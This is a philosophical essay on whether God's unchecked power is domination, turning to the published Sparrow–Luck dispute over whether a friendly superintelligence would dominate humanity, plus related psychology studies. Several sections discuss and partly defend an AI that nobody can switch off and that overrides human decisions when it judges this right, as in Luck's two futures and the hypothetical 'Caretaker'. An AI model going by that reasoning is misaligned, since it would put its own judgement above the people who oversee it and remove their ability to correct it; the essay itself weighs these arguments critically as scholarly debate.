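Alimi assumes that slavery is unjust because the master has uncontrolled power over the slave. Kolodny would disagree, because he thinks the deeper wrong is inferior rank. Some theorists of domination also disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two equally quick gunslingers in a lawless place. Either can kill the other at any time, so each depends on the other's will. Callum Zavos MacRae argues they do not dominate each other, because the complaint against slavers and tyrants was always about unequal status. Dorothea Gädeke also thinks domination depends on a social order that denies some people the standing they deserve.

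On a view like this, slavery is wrong because the master treats an equal as an inferior. Human beings are not God's equals, so his rule over them does not do this. Believers can then say that domination between people is always unjust, while God's rule is not. They no longer need Alimi's dental advice, because they can condemn slavery without condemning all uncontrolled power.

The Morlock example does not fully answer this reply. The Eloi are better than the Morlocks in some respects, but both are finite animals with a common ancestor, while believers think God differs from creatures in kind. Still, the example shows that pointing out one party's superiority is not enough. Enslaving the Morlocks may be wrong because they can understand what is happening to them and object to it, and human beings can do the same in relation to God. Believers therefore need to explain why God's superiority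 gives him a right that no other superiority could give.

Theories based on status also make protest more important than Alimi allows. Pettit himself writes that dominated people do not count as "a voice worth hearing". If domination consists mainly in being denied that standing, it matters a great deal that God answers Job in person and defends Job's words against the friends. But Job waited a long time on an ash heap for a reply, and got one only because God chose to speak.

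### One agent among others

Alimi's case also depends on thinking of God as an agent who can interfere in people's lives. A hurricane can destroy a family's house without dominating them, because it has no will.

Hewitt (2024), in *Liberating God*, defends a form of classical theism on which God is very unlike a person, with no emotions, no responses to creatures and no mental states distinct from himself. Hewitt also accepts the non-competitive agency that Aquinas and Tanner defend, so that God and Martin Luther King could each be entirely responsible for the same act of liberation. If God is not one more party to a relationship, he is not a stronger party who can push a weaker one aside. Alimi takes Geach's remark to mean that people have no chance against God, but it may instead mean that God and people don't compete, which would support the opposite conclusion.

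Alimi recognises that a God without a will might not dominate anyone, so he restricts his argument to a personal God. He says that most classical theists either accept that God is personal or would if they could. The restriction is fair, because believers do not usually pray to an impersonal force. Brian Davies, a Dominican philosopher, denies that God is a moral agent with duties to perform or neglect. If he is right, God cannot act unjustly towards Job, but it is then unclear what Job means when he appeals to God's justice.

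Hewitt needs a God who acts, because he wants to say that God takes the side of the oppressed and frees them. If the Israelites can thank God for drowning Pharaoh's army, it seems arbitrary to say that Job cannot complain to him about the storm that killed his children. Non-competition also gives people no control over what God brings about through and around them, and this lack of control is the main reason Alimi thinks they are dominated.

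### God might give people a power to stop him

Nobody seems to have published a full reply to Alimi yet, but some theologians share his concern. The Reformed churches, which descend from John Calvin and other Swiss reformers, have a reputation for worshipping a tyrant. Henreckson (2019) reports in *The Covenanting God* that the historian John Neville Figgis compared Hobbes's absolute sovereign with the God of Calvinism, whose power seemed to him just as "unchecked by law, justice or conscience". *Reformed Theology and the Politics of Divine Authority* (2025), a paper from the American Academy of Religion's meeting, argues that one strand of the Reformed tradition is chiefly concerned with non-domination and aims to remove domination from its theology. It treats the threat of domination as running through all of Reformed theology, including its politics, and as a more constructive problem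 than earlier accounts suggest.

Alimi invites classical theists to take the problem seriously, but he does not claim to have refuted their view. He ends with a hint about what a solution would need. Nobody can make God subject to laws like those that restrain parents, but God might give people a power to block his interference in their lives. A theologian who took up this idea would have to explain how God gives people this power, who has it, how they can use it and what happens when they succeed, and show that God is still good, all-powerful, sovereign and dependent on nothing.

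Lending people this power would not be enough, because they would have it only as long as God allowed, just as the kind master's slave has freedoms only as long as the master allows them. A promise might work better. Suppose God promised a woman not to do something to her unless she agreed. As with God's covenant promises, only she could release him, so the decision would be hers, and a God who cannot do wrong could not break his word. God's inability to do wrong gives people no control by itself, but combined with such a promise it would give them some. The promise would not make God less powerful in the sense most classical theists care about, since they already agree that he cannot break a promise.

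It is much harder to say who should have the power. If everyone could veto anything God might do to them, Pharaoh could have vetoed the exodus. Many Christians already believe in a narrower power, since they think God lets people refuse his grace and forces nobody to love him. On the traditional view, though, a person who refuses grace until death goes to hell. Job had this power throughout his ordeal and could choose whether to curse God, but he could not use it to protect his children.

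## What gives a supreme power the right to command

A footballer owes the referee obedience, whereas a man who gives in to a mugger is only being prudent.

Believers can use this distinction against Alimi's comparison of God with a slaveholder. They can say that God, unlike the slaveholder, has a right to be obeyed. If so, a person who obeys God does what she ought to do, and need not be cringing before superior strength. But believers then have to explain what gives God this right.

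An example helps test the answers. A stranger pulls Nora out of a flooded river. Over the next year she learns that he is kind, wants nothing from her and is never wrong. He tells her which mole to show a doctor and which of two employers is about to go bankrupt. Then he tells her to sell her house and move to Aberdeen. Nora would be foolish to ignore him, but it is less clear whether she has a duty to go simply because he told her to.

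### Hobbes: the right of irresistible power

Thomas Hobbes thought that God's right to rule comes from his strength. In *Of the Kingdom of God by Nature*, chapter 31 of *Leviathan*, he derives it from what he says about human government:

1. By nature everyone has a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else.
2. Nobody is strong enough to enforce this right, so for safety's sake people give it up and agree to set up a sovereign.
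3. Someone with irresistible power would have had no reason to give it up.
4. God has irresistible power, so he keeps the right that everyone else gave up.

Hobbes says that God has the right to rule because he is omnipotent, not because he created people or because they owe him gratitude. He writes that dominion belongs to God "not as Creator and gracious, but as omnipotent".

It follows that God may make people suffer even if they have done nothing wrong. Hobbes finds this view in the Book of Job, where God accepts that Job is innocent but defends his treatment of Job by pointing to his own power. Hobbes takes God's speech as a complete answer, though many readers find it evasive.

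The argument is weak because by "right" Hobbes means only a liberty, the freedom to do something without breaking any duty. Two castaways who spot the same coconut are each at liberty to take it, and neither has a duty to let the other have it. If God's right to rule is only a liberty, he does no wrong by ruling people, but they do no wrong by resisting him either. Hobbes needs a separate explanation of why they should obey, and in an earlier book, *De Cive*, he says that the obligation comes from their weakness, which is also why a victim gives in to a mugger.

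In the same chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that those who deny God "may shake off their ease, but not their yoke", since God's power reaches everybody. But a king in the proper sense rules by giving commands that his subjects recognise, so God's subjects are only those who believe that he governs the world and has given it laws. Hobbes classes everyone else as God's enemies, who have no duty to obey and nothing to protect them.

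Suppose Nora's stranger is also strong enough to put her on the train to Aberdeen, whatever she or the police do. That gives her another reason to pack, but it doesn't give her a duty to go.

### Leibniz: a devil could be master of the world

The German philosopher Leibniz thought that a right to command based on power would make God a tyrant. In section 2 of his *Discourse on Metaphysics* (1686), he asks why anyone should praise God for what he has done if he would have been equally praiseworthy for doing the opposite. If God's will settles what is good, only "a certain despotic power" remains, which fits the tyrants' definition of justice as whatever pleases the most powerful. Strickland (2020) explains in *Discourse on Metaphysics* that Leibniz was arguing against Descartes, who held that God himself sets the standards of goodness.

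Leibniz attacked Hobbes by name in the *Meditation on the Common Concept of Justice*, an unfinished work he drafted around 1702–3. It grew out of a conversation at the court of Hanover about whether justice is arbitrary or as fixed as numbers are. He accused Hobbes of confusing what someone can do with what he ought to do, and of saying nearly the same thing as Thrasymachus, the character in Plato's *Republic* who says that justice is the advantage of the strong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz*, he had himself written approvingly of Thrasymachus in an early work.

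Leibniz imagines that a devil, an intelligent, very powerful and malicious being, is master of the world. People might have to honour him in the hope that he would hurt them less, but he would still be evil. Leibniz also argues that power doesn't make its holder just, because then everyone would be just in proportion to his power. Dionysius the Elder, a tyrant in Sicily, destroyed many honest men and stayed in power, while his less cruel son lost the throne and became a schoolteacher in Corinth. If power made rulers just, the father would have been the more just of the two.

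Hobbes has an answer to the second argument. He had told Bishop Bramhall, in their dispute about free will, that only irresistible power justifies whatever its holder does. Neither Dionysius had such power, but the devil would, so Hobbes has to accept that the devil would rule by right.

Leibniz tries to show where Hobbes goes wrong. People who can hurt one another have an obvious motive to behave justly, so Leibniz imagines an immortal, invulnerable being with nothing to fear or hope for from us, and asks whether it would be obliged not to harm us. Hobbes, he says, would answer that it would not. But Christians believe that God treats people justly although they could never make war on him, so God's justice must have a source other than fear. Leibniz finds it in the pleasure a good being takes in perfection, which truly generous people also feel. He defines justice as the charity of the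 wise, meaning goodness to others guided by wisdom. He thinks justice is the same for God and people, just as arithmetic is the same for people and angels, though God has it perfectly.

This is a convincing case that justice must limit power, but it is less helpful about the right to command. If justice, like arithmetic, does not depend on God's decision, his commands seem only to tell people what is already just, as a teacher tells pupils that seven eights are fifty-six. That may be enough to explain the commands against murder and theft, but the Israelites had no reason to avoid pork until God told them to. Being just and wise does not give someone the right to rule either. Even the wisest woman in a town is not its mayor unless somebody appoints her.

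Leibniz calls God the sovereign master of bodies and souls, and says that under him human masters are the fellow citizens of their slaves. Jorati (2019), in *Leibniz on Slavery and the Ownership of Human Beings*, asks how this fits with Leibniz's claim that rational souls are "naturally and inalienably free". Jorati answers that God's rule does not undermine their freedom, because he aims at the happiness of all rational souls. That aim distinguishes God from most slaveholders, but not from Pettit's kind master, who also wanted his slave to be happy.

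### Murphy: excellent reasons and no authority

Mark Murphy, a philosopher at Georgetown University (not the Jeffrie Murphy who answered Rachels), asks in *An Essay on Divine Authority* (2002) what would give God practical authority. Practical authority is the standing to put people under an obligation simply by commanding them. Most believers and unbelievers assume that if God exists, he has this standing over everybody. Murphy calls this claim the authority thesis and thinks that none of the usual arguments for it succeed.

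*An Essay on Divine Authority* does accept a weaker claim, the compliance thesis, which says that people always have decisive reason to do what God commands. It argues that someone who sincerely commands an act implies that the other person has decisive reason to do it. God cannot be insincere or mistaken, so whenever he commands something, that reason exists. But the command need not be what creates the reason. If a smoke alarm never went off without a fire, a family would always have decisive reason to leave the house when they heard it. Staying would be foolish, but it would not be disobedience, because their reason to leave is the fire.

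If the stranger says Nora should move to Aberdeen, his knowledge means she can be certain that there is a good reason to go, even if she never finds out what it is. He is an infallible expert, and ignoring an expert is often foolish without being disobedient.

His goodness means that he will never tell her to do anything wrong, so he is safe to follow, but it doesn't explain why she has to follow him. Suppose two such strangers told Nora to move, one to Aberdeen and the other to Cork, and both places would suit her equally well. If being wise and good were enough for authority, she would have a duty to live in both.

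Nora also owes the stranger a great deal for saving her life, and she ought to thank him and help him if he is ever in trouble. But a person who owes gratitude normally has some choice about how to show it, and a rescuer who returns a year later with instructions is demanding repayment for a gift. Leibniz's view suggests that she owes him even less. He says that a drowning man could justly complain of a passer-by who would not throw him a rope, and would think him wicked, even an enemy. If the stranger saved Nora without much trouble or danger, he did only what he ought to have done.

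A believer may object that God has done far more than pull someone out of a river, because he gives people their whole existence at every moment. This much larger debt would be a reason for boundless thanks, and perhaps for obeying as a way of giving thanks, but it would still be a debt of gratitude rather than a right to command.

Combining these titles does not help either. The stranger has had all of them from the start, along with irresistible strength, and Nora would still seem to be within her rights to thank him and stay where she was.

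Murphy thinks the missing element is Nora's own decision. People come under God's authority when they choose to let his decisions replace their own in their reasoning about what to do. They have decisive reason to make that choice, and those who refuse are making a serious mistake. But until they make it, God's commands do not obligate them. He bases this on human beings being "in large measure self-directing", able to understand reasons, weigh them and decide. So Nora would have a duty to move if she had agreed to be guided by the stranger, because she would have given him the right to decide.

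One odd result is that an atheist who lies does wrong, since lying is wrong anyway, but does not disobey God. Hobbes also said that atheists are not God's subjects, and concluded that they are his enemies. For Murphy, they have only failed to do something they had every reason to do. Many believers will find this too mild, because they think that sinners wrong God by defying him and that he may punish them for it. Murphy's God could still have other grounds for punishing an atheist who lies, but not disobedience, because the atheist was not obliged to obey.

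### Hadsell: God as parent

Nicholas Hadsell agrees with Murphy about power, knowledge, goodness and gratitude, but thinks that Murphy missed a title that does not wait for anyone's consent. In "Divine authority as divine parenthood" (2025), he argues that God has authority over people because he is their parent. Swan (2026), in *How does God relate to mature rational agents?*, sets out his reasoning before criticising it:

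1. God is our parent because he caused us to exist.
2. Parents have duties to their children. God made people with a deep need for a relationship with him, so he has a duty to relate to them.
3. God is holy and people are not, so he must first make them holy.
4. Making people holy involves their wills, so God must be able to command them whether or not they consent.

This argument is ingenious because it bases authority on what God owes people rather than on what they owe him. A father may send his daughter to bed because he has to look after her, not because she is in his debt for being born. The argument also does not imply that God owns people because he created them. Leibniz had objected to the royalist writer Robert Filmer that parents do not own the children they produce and bring up in the way that people own a horse or a dog they have bred.

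Suppose the stranger turns out to be Nora's father. If she were six, he could tell her that they were moving to Aberdeen, and she would have to go. But Nora is forty, so she may listen to him and still stay home. John Locke thought parental authority ends when a child develops the use of reason. Hadsell replies that this isn't obvious, because parents may have duties all their lives, and making someone holy is the kind of task that takes a lifetime.

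Kyle Swan, a philosopher at California State University, Sacramento, answers that Hadsell has confused lasting responsibilities with lasting authority. Parents still worry about their grown children's money and marriages, and may advise, warn and plead, but they can no longer order them to eat their vegetables or be home by nine. If grown children still defer to their parents, they do so by choice and can stop, which is closer to Murphy's view than to Hadsell's. Swan also doubts the last step of the argument, because teachers, pastors and friends help make people better, often over many years, without any right to give them orders.

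Hadsell considers a rebel who says she doesn't want to be holy or to have a relationship with God. He answers that she does want this "in her heart of hearts", because God made everyone for union with himself. Swan thinks this may well be true but doesn't establish God's right to command her. The rebel may be foolish and deceive herself about what is good for her, but adults are often wrong about that, and their mistakes don't give anyone else the right to command them.

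Hadsell might say that the comparison with grown children is unfair, because children catch up with their parents but nobody catches up with God. Compared with God, a professor and a toddler may be about equally ignorant. Swan grants that human abilities are incomparably low next to God's, but holds that parental authority ends because an adult has enough reason to run her own life. The case of Nora's stranger seems to support Swan. The stranger's judgement is as far above hers as anyone's could be, yet that did not seem to give him a right to direct her life. So the size of the gap does not matter much, provided that the less capable person can think for herself. Even if Hadsell were right about authority, Alimi would reply that parents whom nothing can restrain also dominate their children.

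### A right that people give

Swan, like Murphy, thinks God gains authority when people agree to it, and he finds this in the Bible's covenants. On Swan's reading, the Israelites could have declined the terms God offered them at Sinai. Later generations do not simply inherit the obligation, because the people renew the covenant on the plains of Moab, under Joshua at Shechem and after the exile, and gather every seventh year to hear it read. The authority also covers only those who are party to the agreement. God's food laws did not apply to the neighbouring peoples, or even to foreigners living among the Israelites. Hadsell finds it strange that God might lack authority over many people, but Swan thinks the Bible describes exactly this.

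Another advantage of the covenant, according to Swan, is that it leaves God less room to supervise people one by one. A father can give each child whatever orders he thinks that child needs, so he may make one daughter finish her homework at the kitchen table and let her more reliable sister do as she likes. Covenant law instead consists of general rules that adults have had a chance to consider before they accept them.

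This fits the laws of Leviticus better than it fits some of the stories. God's order to sacrifice Isaac was not a general rule, and Abraham could not have considered it in advance. Not every covenant required acceptance either, since God simply announces one to Noah. Swan replies that everybody already has reason to obey the rule against killing that God gives Noah. And Rav Avdimi, who pictured God holding Mount Sinai over the Israelites' heads, would not have agreed that they could have declined.

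Rav Avdimi's story raises a difficulty for Murphy as well as Swan. If the stranger could put Nora on the train without her consent, her agreement to do as he says counts for less than if he had to accept a refusal. This is true even if he never mentions his strength and wants her to choose for herself, because she knows how strong he is when she answers.

It is also unclear how much a person can agree to. Jorati notes that the natural lawyers of Leibniz's time, who thought people were free by nature, mostly accepted that someone could make herself a slave in return for food and shelter. If consent were all that mattered, her master would have a right to command her. Leibniz's claim that rational souls are inalienably free implies that she could not give up her freedom this way. Rachels would say the same of a promise to obey God without conditions. Murphy's best reply is probably that God,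 unlike the slave's master, will never ask a person to do anything she lacks good reason to do. But the stranger will never ask Nora to do such a thing either, and most people would think that she may change her mind about letting him run her life. Swan compares the covenant with a marriage, in which a person can freely make a lasting promise and do wrong by walking out. But a wife keeps her own life and judgement, and has usually not promised to obey.

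If Murphy and Swan are right, someone who has accepted God's authority can obey him without being servile, because she is keeping her word. Someone who has not accepted it owes him no obedience, but he has just as much power over her.

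## The published dispute over God and a friendly superintelligence

A friendly superintelligence would have power over people whether or not they had accepted its authority. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (*AI & Society*, 2023) that this alone would make them its slaves. Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, replied in that journal by asking whether the same reasoning would give people grounds to hope that there is no God.

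### Sparrow: the pets of kind owners are still pets

Sparrow is writing against people who worry about the "Friendly AI problem", the problem of ensuring that superintelligent machines go on caring about human beings. He thinks that solving it would leave the worst feature of Minsky's future in place, since people would still survive only as long as the machines allowed it. Pettit defines domination as the capacity to interfere arbitrarily, so the machines would dominate people even if they never interfered.

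Sparrow argues that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that even if a friendly machine interfered only in people's interests, they would not be free unless they could resist its power.

A superintelligence with a more modest role might ask people what they want and carry out their decisions, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this, but he thinks citizens must also be able to stop a government whose reasons do not convince them and, as a last resort, overthrow it. A pupils' council does not govern a school if the headmaster can ignore its votes, even if he has followed every one for twenty years. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to limit its power, and Sparrow points out that this is why they worry about whether it would be friendly.

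For Sparrow, the hardest case is a superintelligence whose designers could guarantee that it would never want to harm people. He admits that this case stretches republican ideas about liberty to their limits, but holds that people would still be unfree, because the machine could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it could not act against humanity's interests, presumably because it could never want to. He questions whether something with such limits on its desires would be a genuine agent, and doubts that anyone could impose them on a superintelligence. Permanently fixing its motives would also be dangerous, because its idea of human interests might not match people's own.

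Sparrow's case here rests partly on a doubt that designers could build a machine incapable of turning on people. If they could, he would be left with the complaint that people had no say in what it did. The subjects of Morriston's flawless Bonnie Chance could make the same complaint.

Sparrow also applies the eyeball test. He writes that looking into a superintelligence's CCTV cameras is unlikely to reassure anyone that it regards them as an equal. He argues that people would have a strong incentive to pander to it, as dogs and cats please their owners for food, and would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might react. He thinks many women and many employees already know what living this way is like.

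He suspects that writers on friendly AI overlook all this partly because powerful technology companies and their founders pay for much of their work. That may be so, but it doesn't affect whether they are wrong. He allows that people should perhaps agree to become AI's pets in some circumstances, but only if the benefits were spectacular. He is undecided about whether superintelligence is coming, and concludes that anyone who thinks it might should reconsider whether to research AI at all.

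### Luck turns the argument on God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, uses a plane journey to explain why the best case matters. People board planes despite the risk of a crash because the best and most likely outcome is a safe arrival. If the best possible outcome were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, people would stay at home without asking about the odds. If Sparrow is right, developing superintelligence is like boarding the second plane, assuming the alternatives are no worse.

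Luck's version of Sparrow's argument can be shortened to four steps:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate us.
4. So we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

He then replaces "a friendly superintelligence" with "God". His target is what he calls a pro-theist, someone who would like God to exist whether or not she believes God does. If she accepts Sparrow's argument, she must either find a relevant difference between God and the machine or become an anti-theist.

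Luck borrows his idea of God from Richard Swinburne, an English philosopher of religion. Swinburne's God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free. His goodness follows from his knowledge and freedom, because he knows which action is best and no irrational influence stops him from doing it. For Luck's purposes, God needs only at least as much power, knowledge and goodness as the machine. He must be able to intervene in the world, but he need not ever have done so.

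Luck looks for differences by going through Sparrow's points about the machine:

- **Goodness.** Pettit counts paternalism as domination, because someone who overrules you for your own good is acting on his interpretation of your interests and not on yours. God's interpretation would be better than any human being's, but people would still have no control over his interference.
- **Consultation.** A good God might ask people's opinion before, for example, flooding the world. They could not remove him from power if they disliked his decision, and by Sparrow's standard that ability is what would keep them free.
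- **Limits on what he can want.** Luck thinks Sparrow is too quick to doubt that a machine with hardwired goodwill would be an agent. Most people could not form a genuine desire to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. God cannot want anything immoral or irrational, and philosophers do not usually think this prevents him from being an agent either.
- **The eyeball test.** God surpasses people by even more than a superintelligence would, so they cannot meet his eye as equals.

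Luck concludes that none of these distinguishes God from the machine. His point about limits also strengthens the case for the machine, though he makes little of this. Sparrow said that people would stay free if a superintelligence could not act against their interests, but doubted that such a thing would be an agent. If Luck is right, that doubt is unfounded, and Sparrow's only remaining objection is the practical difficulty of building it. The story of Job suggests that God can act against people's interests, so he would still fail Sparrow's test.

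Luck took his list from Sparrow's article rather than from theology, and this matters because the list leaves out what believers usually rely on when they think God's power harmless. They usually argue that he is the source of people's own powers, that he has a covenant with them, or that he has a right to command. A God defined only by power, knowledge and goodness need not have any of these features, so his resemblance to a superintelligence is hardly surprising. Luck shows that the two are alike if God is defined only in this way, and a follower of Aquinas could agree.

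Luck also uses a remark of Pettit's against Sparrow. In *Republicanism*, Pettit worries that his recommendations for a state without domination may be an unattainable wish-list, and that perhaps only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain such a state. Luck accepts that this may be mere rhetoric, but suggests that Pettit's intuitions may favour such rulers. This reads too much into the remark, because Pettit was worried that human officials would be too weak or corruptible to keep a republic's rules. An incorruptible official who keeps rules that citizens can enforce is very different from a ruler whom nobody can hold to any rules.

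### Two futures

Having found no difference, Luck denies that people should want as much freedom as possible. He asks readers to compare two futures. In both, people use a friendly superintelligence to develop technologies that transform them, and they become decadent despite its efforts. Afraid of losing their luxuries, they decide to attack any alien civilisation that has a superintelligence or may soon have one. In one future, the friendly superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all sentient life, while in the other it can act against those interests and stops them.

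Luck thinks the future in which the machine steps in is better, although the machine dominates people and goes against their interests at the time. He infers that people should want a superintelligence that never acts against their interests for the wrong reasons, and should not mind if it sometimes does so for the right ones. They would then have what he calls optimal freedom, the most freedom possible under a dominator that interferes only when it is right to. Such a dominator would weigh each interference against the freedom it would take away. It would leave alone a parent who scolded a child a little too harshly, but stop one who burned a child with a cigarette.

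It is hard to disagree with Luck about which future is better, but Sparrow could agree with him and keep his own conclusion, because Sparrow recommends building neither the machine that intervenes nor the one that stands by. Luck's story leaves that option out. The people in it transform themselves with technologies they developed using the superintelligence, so when the machine intervenes, it prevents a disaster that it helped make possible.

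Republicans also want murderers stopped, but by police who answer to courts, and courts that answer to the public. Luck's case is unusual because the whole human public has gone bad, which leaves no decent human authority to supervise the police. But the aliens have a strong interest in the matter, and a court that included them could authorise the intervention. The story is therefore a good argument that humanity should not have the last word on whether it may exterminate everyone else, but a much weaker one for a superintelligence that nobody can check.

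Sparrow and Luck are also closer than their papers' titles suggest. Sparrow says that concern for freedom gives people a strong reason to avoid superintelligence, but allows that other considerations might occasionally outweigh it. Luck's futures show that this can happen. Luck never denies that people would lose some freedom, so both think life under a friendly superintelligence would be worse in that respect, but they disagree about how much the loss should count.

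### Gheaus on parents

Luck takes a more familiar case of acceptable domination from Anca Gheaus, a political philosopher who wrote about child-rearing in 2021. Gheaus accepts that parents dominate their children, but she argues that removing their power to act against a child's interests with impunity would sacrifice things that matter more to the child, including good care and intimacy. An official in every living room could stop a father from being unfair at bedtime, but the family would lose much of its closeness. Gheaus concludes that parents should bring up children in the least dominating way they can, which is close to Luck's idea of optimal freedom.

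Luck uses the example of children only to show that domination is sometimes permissible. He does not say that adults are like children, and he allows that children are vulnerable in ways that may justify dominating them when dominating an adult would be wrong.

It does show that, but Gheaus's reason applies only where the weaker party needs the stronger one's care and could not get it without being dominated. Children need someone to raise them, whereas adults have so far managed without a superintelligence. Under Gheaus's standard, the least dominating arrangement would ordinarily be not to build one. The exception would be a catastrophe that only a superintelligence could avert, and Sparrow might accept building one in that case too.

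### The right kind of agent

Luck says a friendly superintelligence may well be very bad, but claims that people's loss of freedom would not be the reason, provided the right kind of agent takes the freedom away. That agent would give people as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere for the right reasons. Luck is not particularly confident that a superintelligence would be like this, but hopes he would not begrudge its existence if it were.

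Luck's argument depends almost entirely on this condition, and the agent itself decides which reasons are right, how much freedom is possible and when interference is worthwhile. To the people under it, it would be like Pettit's kind master, but with much better judgement. Luck could answer that the master has no good reason to own anybody, whereas the agent has a good reason for its power. But justified power can still lower the standing of the person subject to it. Suppose a court rightly puts a guardian in charge of a man's money because he keeps giving it to swindlers. He is safer, but he now has to ask permission to buy a coat. He can at least ask the court to end the arrangement, while people under Luck's agent would have no court to ask. Luck's subject is freedom rather than dignity, so a reader could accept his whole argument and still think that these people had lost standing.

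Being content that something exists also requires less justification than creating it. A citizen may live happily under an old monarchy and still vote against founding a new one. If God exists, nobody chose that, but a superintelligence would exist only because people decided to build it.

Luck extends his conclusion to benevolent aliens advanced enough to interfere with humanity whenever they liked. He finds it suspect, and absurdly human-centred, to wish that no such civilisation existed. But a person can be delighted that the aliens exist and wish only that they could not reach Earth. Sparrow likewise objects to the superintelligence's power. A person cannot separate the two wishes in the case of God, because a God without power over people would not be the God of classical theism.

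A reader who is sure that God's existence would be welcome can use the comparison with God to conclude that Sparrow has made a mistake, but an anti-theist can accept Sparrow's conclusion about both God and a friendly superintelligence. Luck himself had co-written a defence of Nagel's hope for a godless universe, and Alimi has since argued that God does dominate people.

So the reader has to decide which judgement she is surer of. People disagree about the pets as well as about God. Luck quotes Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, as saying that people want to be the family pet and be taken care of. But most people on both sides agree that the slave of a kind master is unfree, and Sparrow starts from that judgement. Luck starts from the view that it would be good if God existed, which many of the people he hopes to persuade reject or doubt. His comparison is therefore more useful for reassuring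 believers than for persuading people who lack their confidence in God.

In *There is no “AI” in “Freedom” or in “God”*, a two-page reply in the same journal, Koutsakis and Giannakaki (2024) call Luck's approach highly problematic if people understand how a superintelligence works, and even more problematic if they don't. The charge is easy to support if nobody understands the machine, because nobody could then tell the right kind of agent from one that was only behaving well for the time being. Luck's condition would therefore not help anyone decide whether to build it. Believers who think God's reasons are beyond them have a similar difficulty, but they don't have to decide whether to create him. If people did understand the machine, they might be able to check that it would interfere only for good reasons, which seems to help Luck's case. But they still could not stop it, which was Sparrow's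 original complaint. The journal printed Luck's article in February 2025, and the exchange seems to have ended there.

### What the experiments found

Luck brings God into the discussion partly because psychologists have found links between people's ideas of God and of AI. He hopes that the good feelings people have when they connect the two will count against Sparrow's view.

Spatola and Urbanska (2020), in *God-like robots*, asked 76 psychology students at a French university, most of them young women, about gods, AI, robots, humans and animals. The questions were adapted from a questionnaire on attitudes to God, and included whether the students could trust the entity to protect them and whether they could see it as bad. The students felt much the same about AI as about robots. A statistical grouping put both with the gods, and put humans with animals. The link between machines and gods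 was much stronger for anger and disappointment (a partial eta squared of 0.43, which means roughly that it accounted for 43 per cent of the variation) than for trust and other positive attitudes (0.07). This gives little support to the positive parallel Luck was looking for.

In their second experiment, 49 people in France had to decide as fast as they could whether strings of letters were real words. Just before each string, they saw a word or phrase for a quarter of a second that referred to a god, an artificial entity, a natural entity or something neutral.

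| What appeared first | Religious words (ms) | Neutral words (ms) | Difference (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divine entity | 603 | 662 | 59 |
| Artificial entity | 593 | 652 | 59 |
| Natural entity | 645 | 653 | 8 |
| Neutral phrase | 660 | 662 | 2 |

Artificial entities made people recognise words like "sanctuary" faster, by as much as gods did. Spatola and Urbanska give effect sizes of 0.16 to 0.19 for these two differences, though their text and table are inconsistent on one of them. The effect size was only 0.04 when they compared gods and machines together against the other two conditions. The significance level they print for the main result also does not match the test statistic beside it. With samples this small, the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

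They also suggest a more ordinary explanation, that people may simply divide the world into things like themselves and things unlike themselves, with gods and machines both in the second group. The students in the first study rated their knowledge of AI as low, and the experiments predate the chatbots that many people now use daily, so participants' answers may come more from films than from experience.

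Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, ran eight experiments with 2,462 participants and reported that people who had been thinking about God were more willing to follow recommendations from AI. Fuqua School of Business' *Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, an account from Cutright's own university, lists films, financial products, dental treatments and romantic partners among the choices. Karataş and Cutright propose that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans are fallible, so they rely less on human advice. They also reported that the use of automated financial advisers among 53,563 people in 21 countries fitted the pattern.

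Moore, Schroeder and colleagues (2024), in *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?*, closely repeated the five experiments that Karataş and Cutright had run online and could not distinguish the effect of thinking about God from zero. FORRT's public atlas of replications, in its entry *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, lists correlations of 0.03, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.00 for four of the five, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Moore and colleagues did not repeat the other three experiments and could not explain why the results differed. Karataş and Cutright (2024) replied, in *Reply to Moore et al.*, that the effect depends on how closely participants follow the instructions and on what they already think of AI.

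*God or the machine* (2026) links stronger religiosity with more negative attitudes to AI, based on two studies, one of them with 411 religious Americans. This finding need not contradict Karataş and Cutright, because being devout is different from having spent a few minutes thinking about God, but it gives Luck no reason to expect that believers will welcome a superintelligence.

Even if the 2023 results had held up, they would concern only advice. Someone who takes a machine's film recommendation can ignore the next one, and Sparrow does not object to using AI in this way. The results would also show only what people feel. Feelings matter more to Sparrow than to Pettit, because Sparrow uses the eyeball test to check whether people feel dominated, and assumes that they can usually tell when they are. If thinking about God made people feel at ease with a machine that had them at its mercy,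 Sparrow would have to say that their feelings had misled them, while on Pettit's version of the test their feelings would make no difference.

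## Which of God's attributes a superintelligence could have

Luck found no relevant difference between God and a friendly superintelligence, but he compared them only on power, knowledge and goodness. Believers usually cite other features of God to explain why God's power does not diminish their dignity. The strong form of the argument from precedent works only if a superintelligence could share those features.

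Suppose people build a superintelligence and call it the Caretaker. It grows food and delivers it to everyone, and its clinics cure most diseases. Before it changes anything, it asks the people affected and does what they decide. In forty years it has overruled people twice, both times by disabling an army's weapons when a government was about to massacre a minority. Nobody could switch it off or defeat it, and hardly anyone wants to.

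| Feature of God | Who relies on it | Could the Caretaker have it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is the source of people's powers and does not compete with them | Aquinas, Rahner, Tanner | No | Its help can take the place of what people do |
| He cannot be other than good | Theists who reply that God never wrongs anyone | Perhaps, but nobody could be sure | People must trust its training, and have no control even if the training worked |
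| He is the only master | Walker and others who use the exclusivity argument | Partly | People may gain standing towards one another, but not towards the machine |
| He makes promises and hears protest | Hartman, Levenson and other covenantal thinkers | Yes, if a machine can promise | The more firmly a promise binds it, the less people are at its mercy |
| He does not compel people by open display | Kant, Hick, Murray | Not while it feeds and consults everyone | Its charm may do more harm than fear |
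| He made us | Hadsell, Walker | No, except for people it might create later | It has no claim as a creator, and people are responsible for building it |

### Helping people and replacing them

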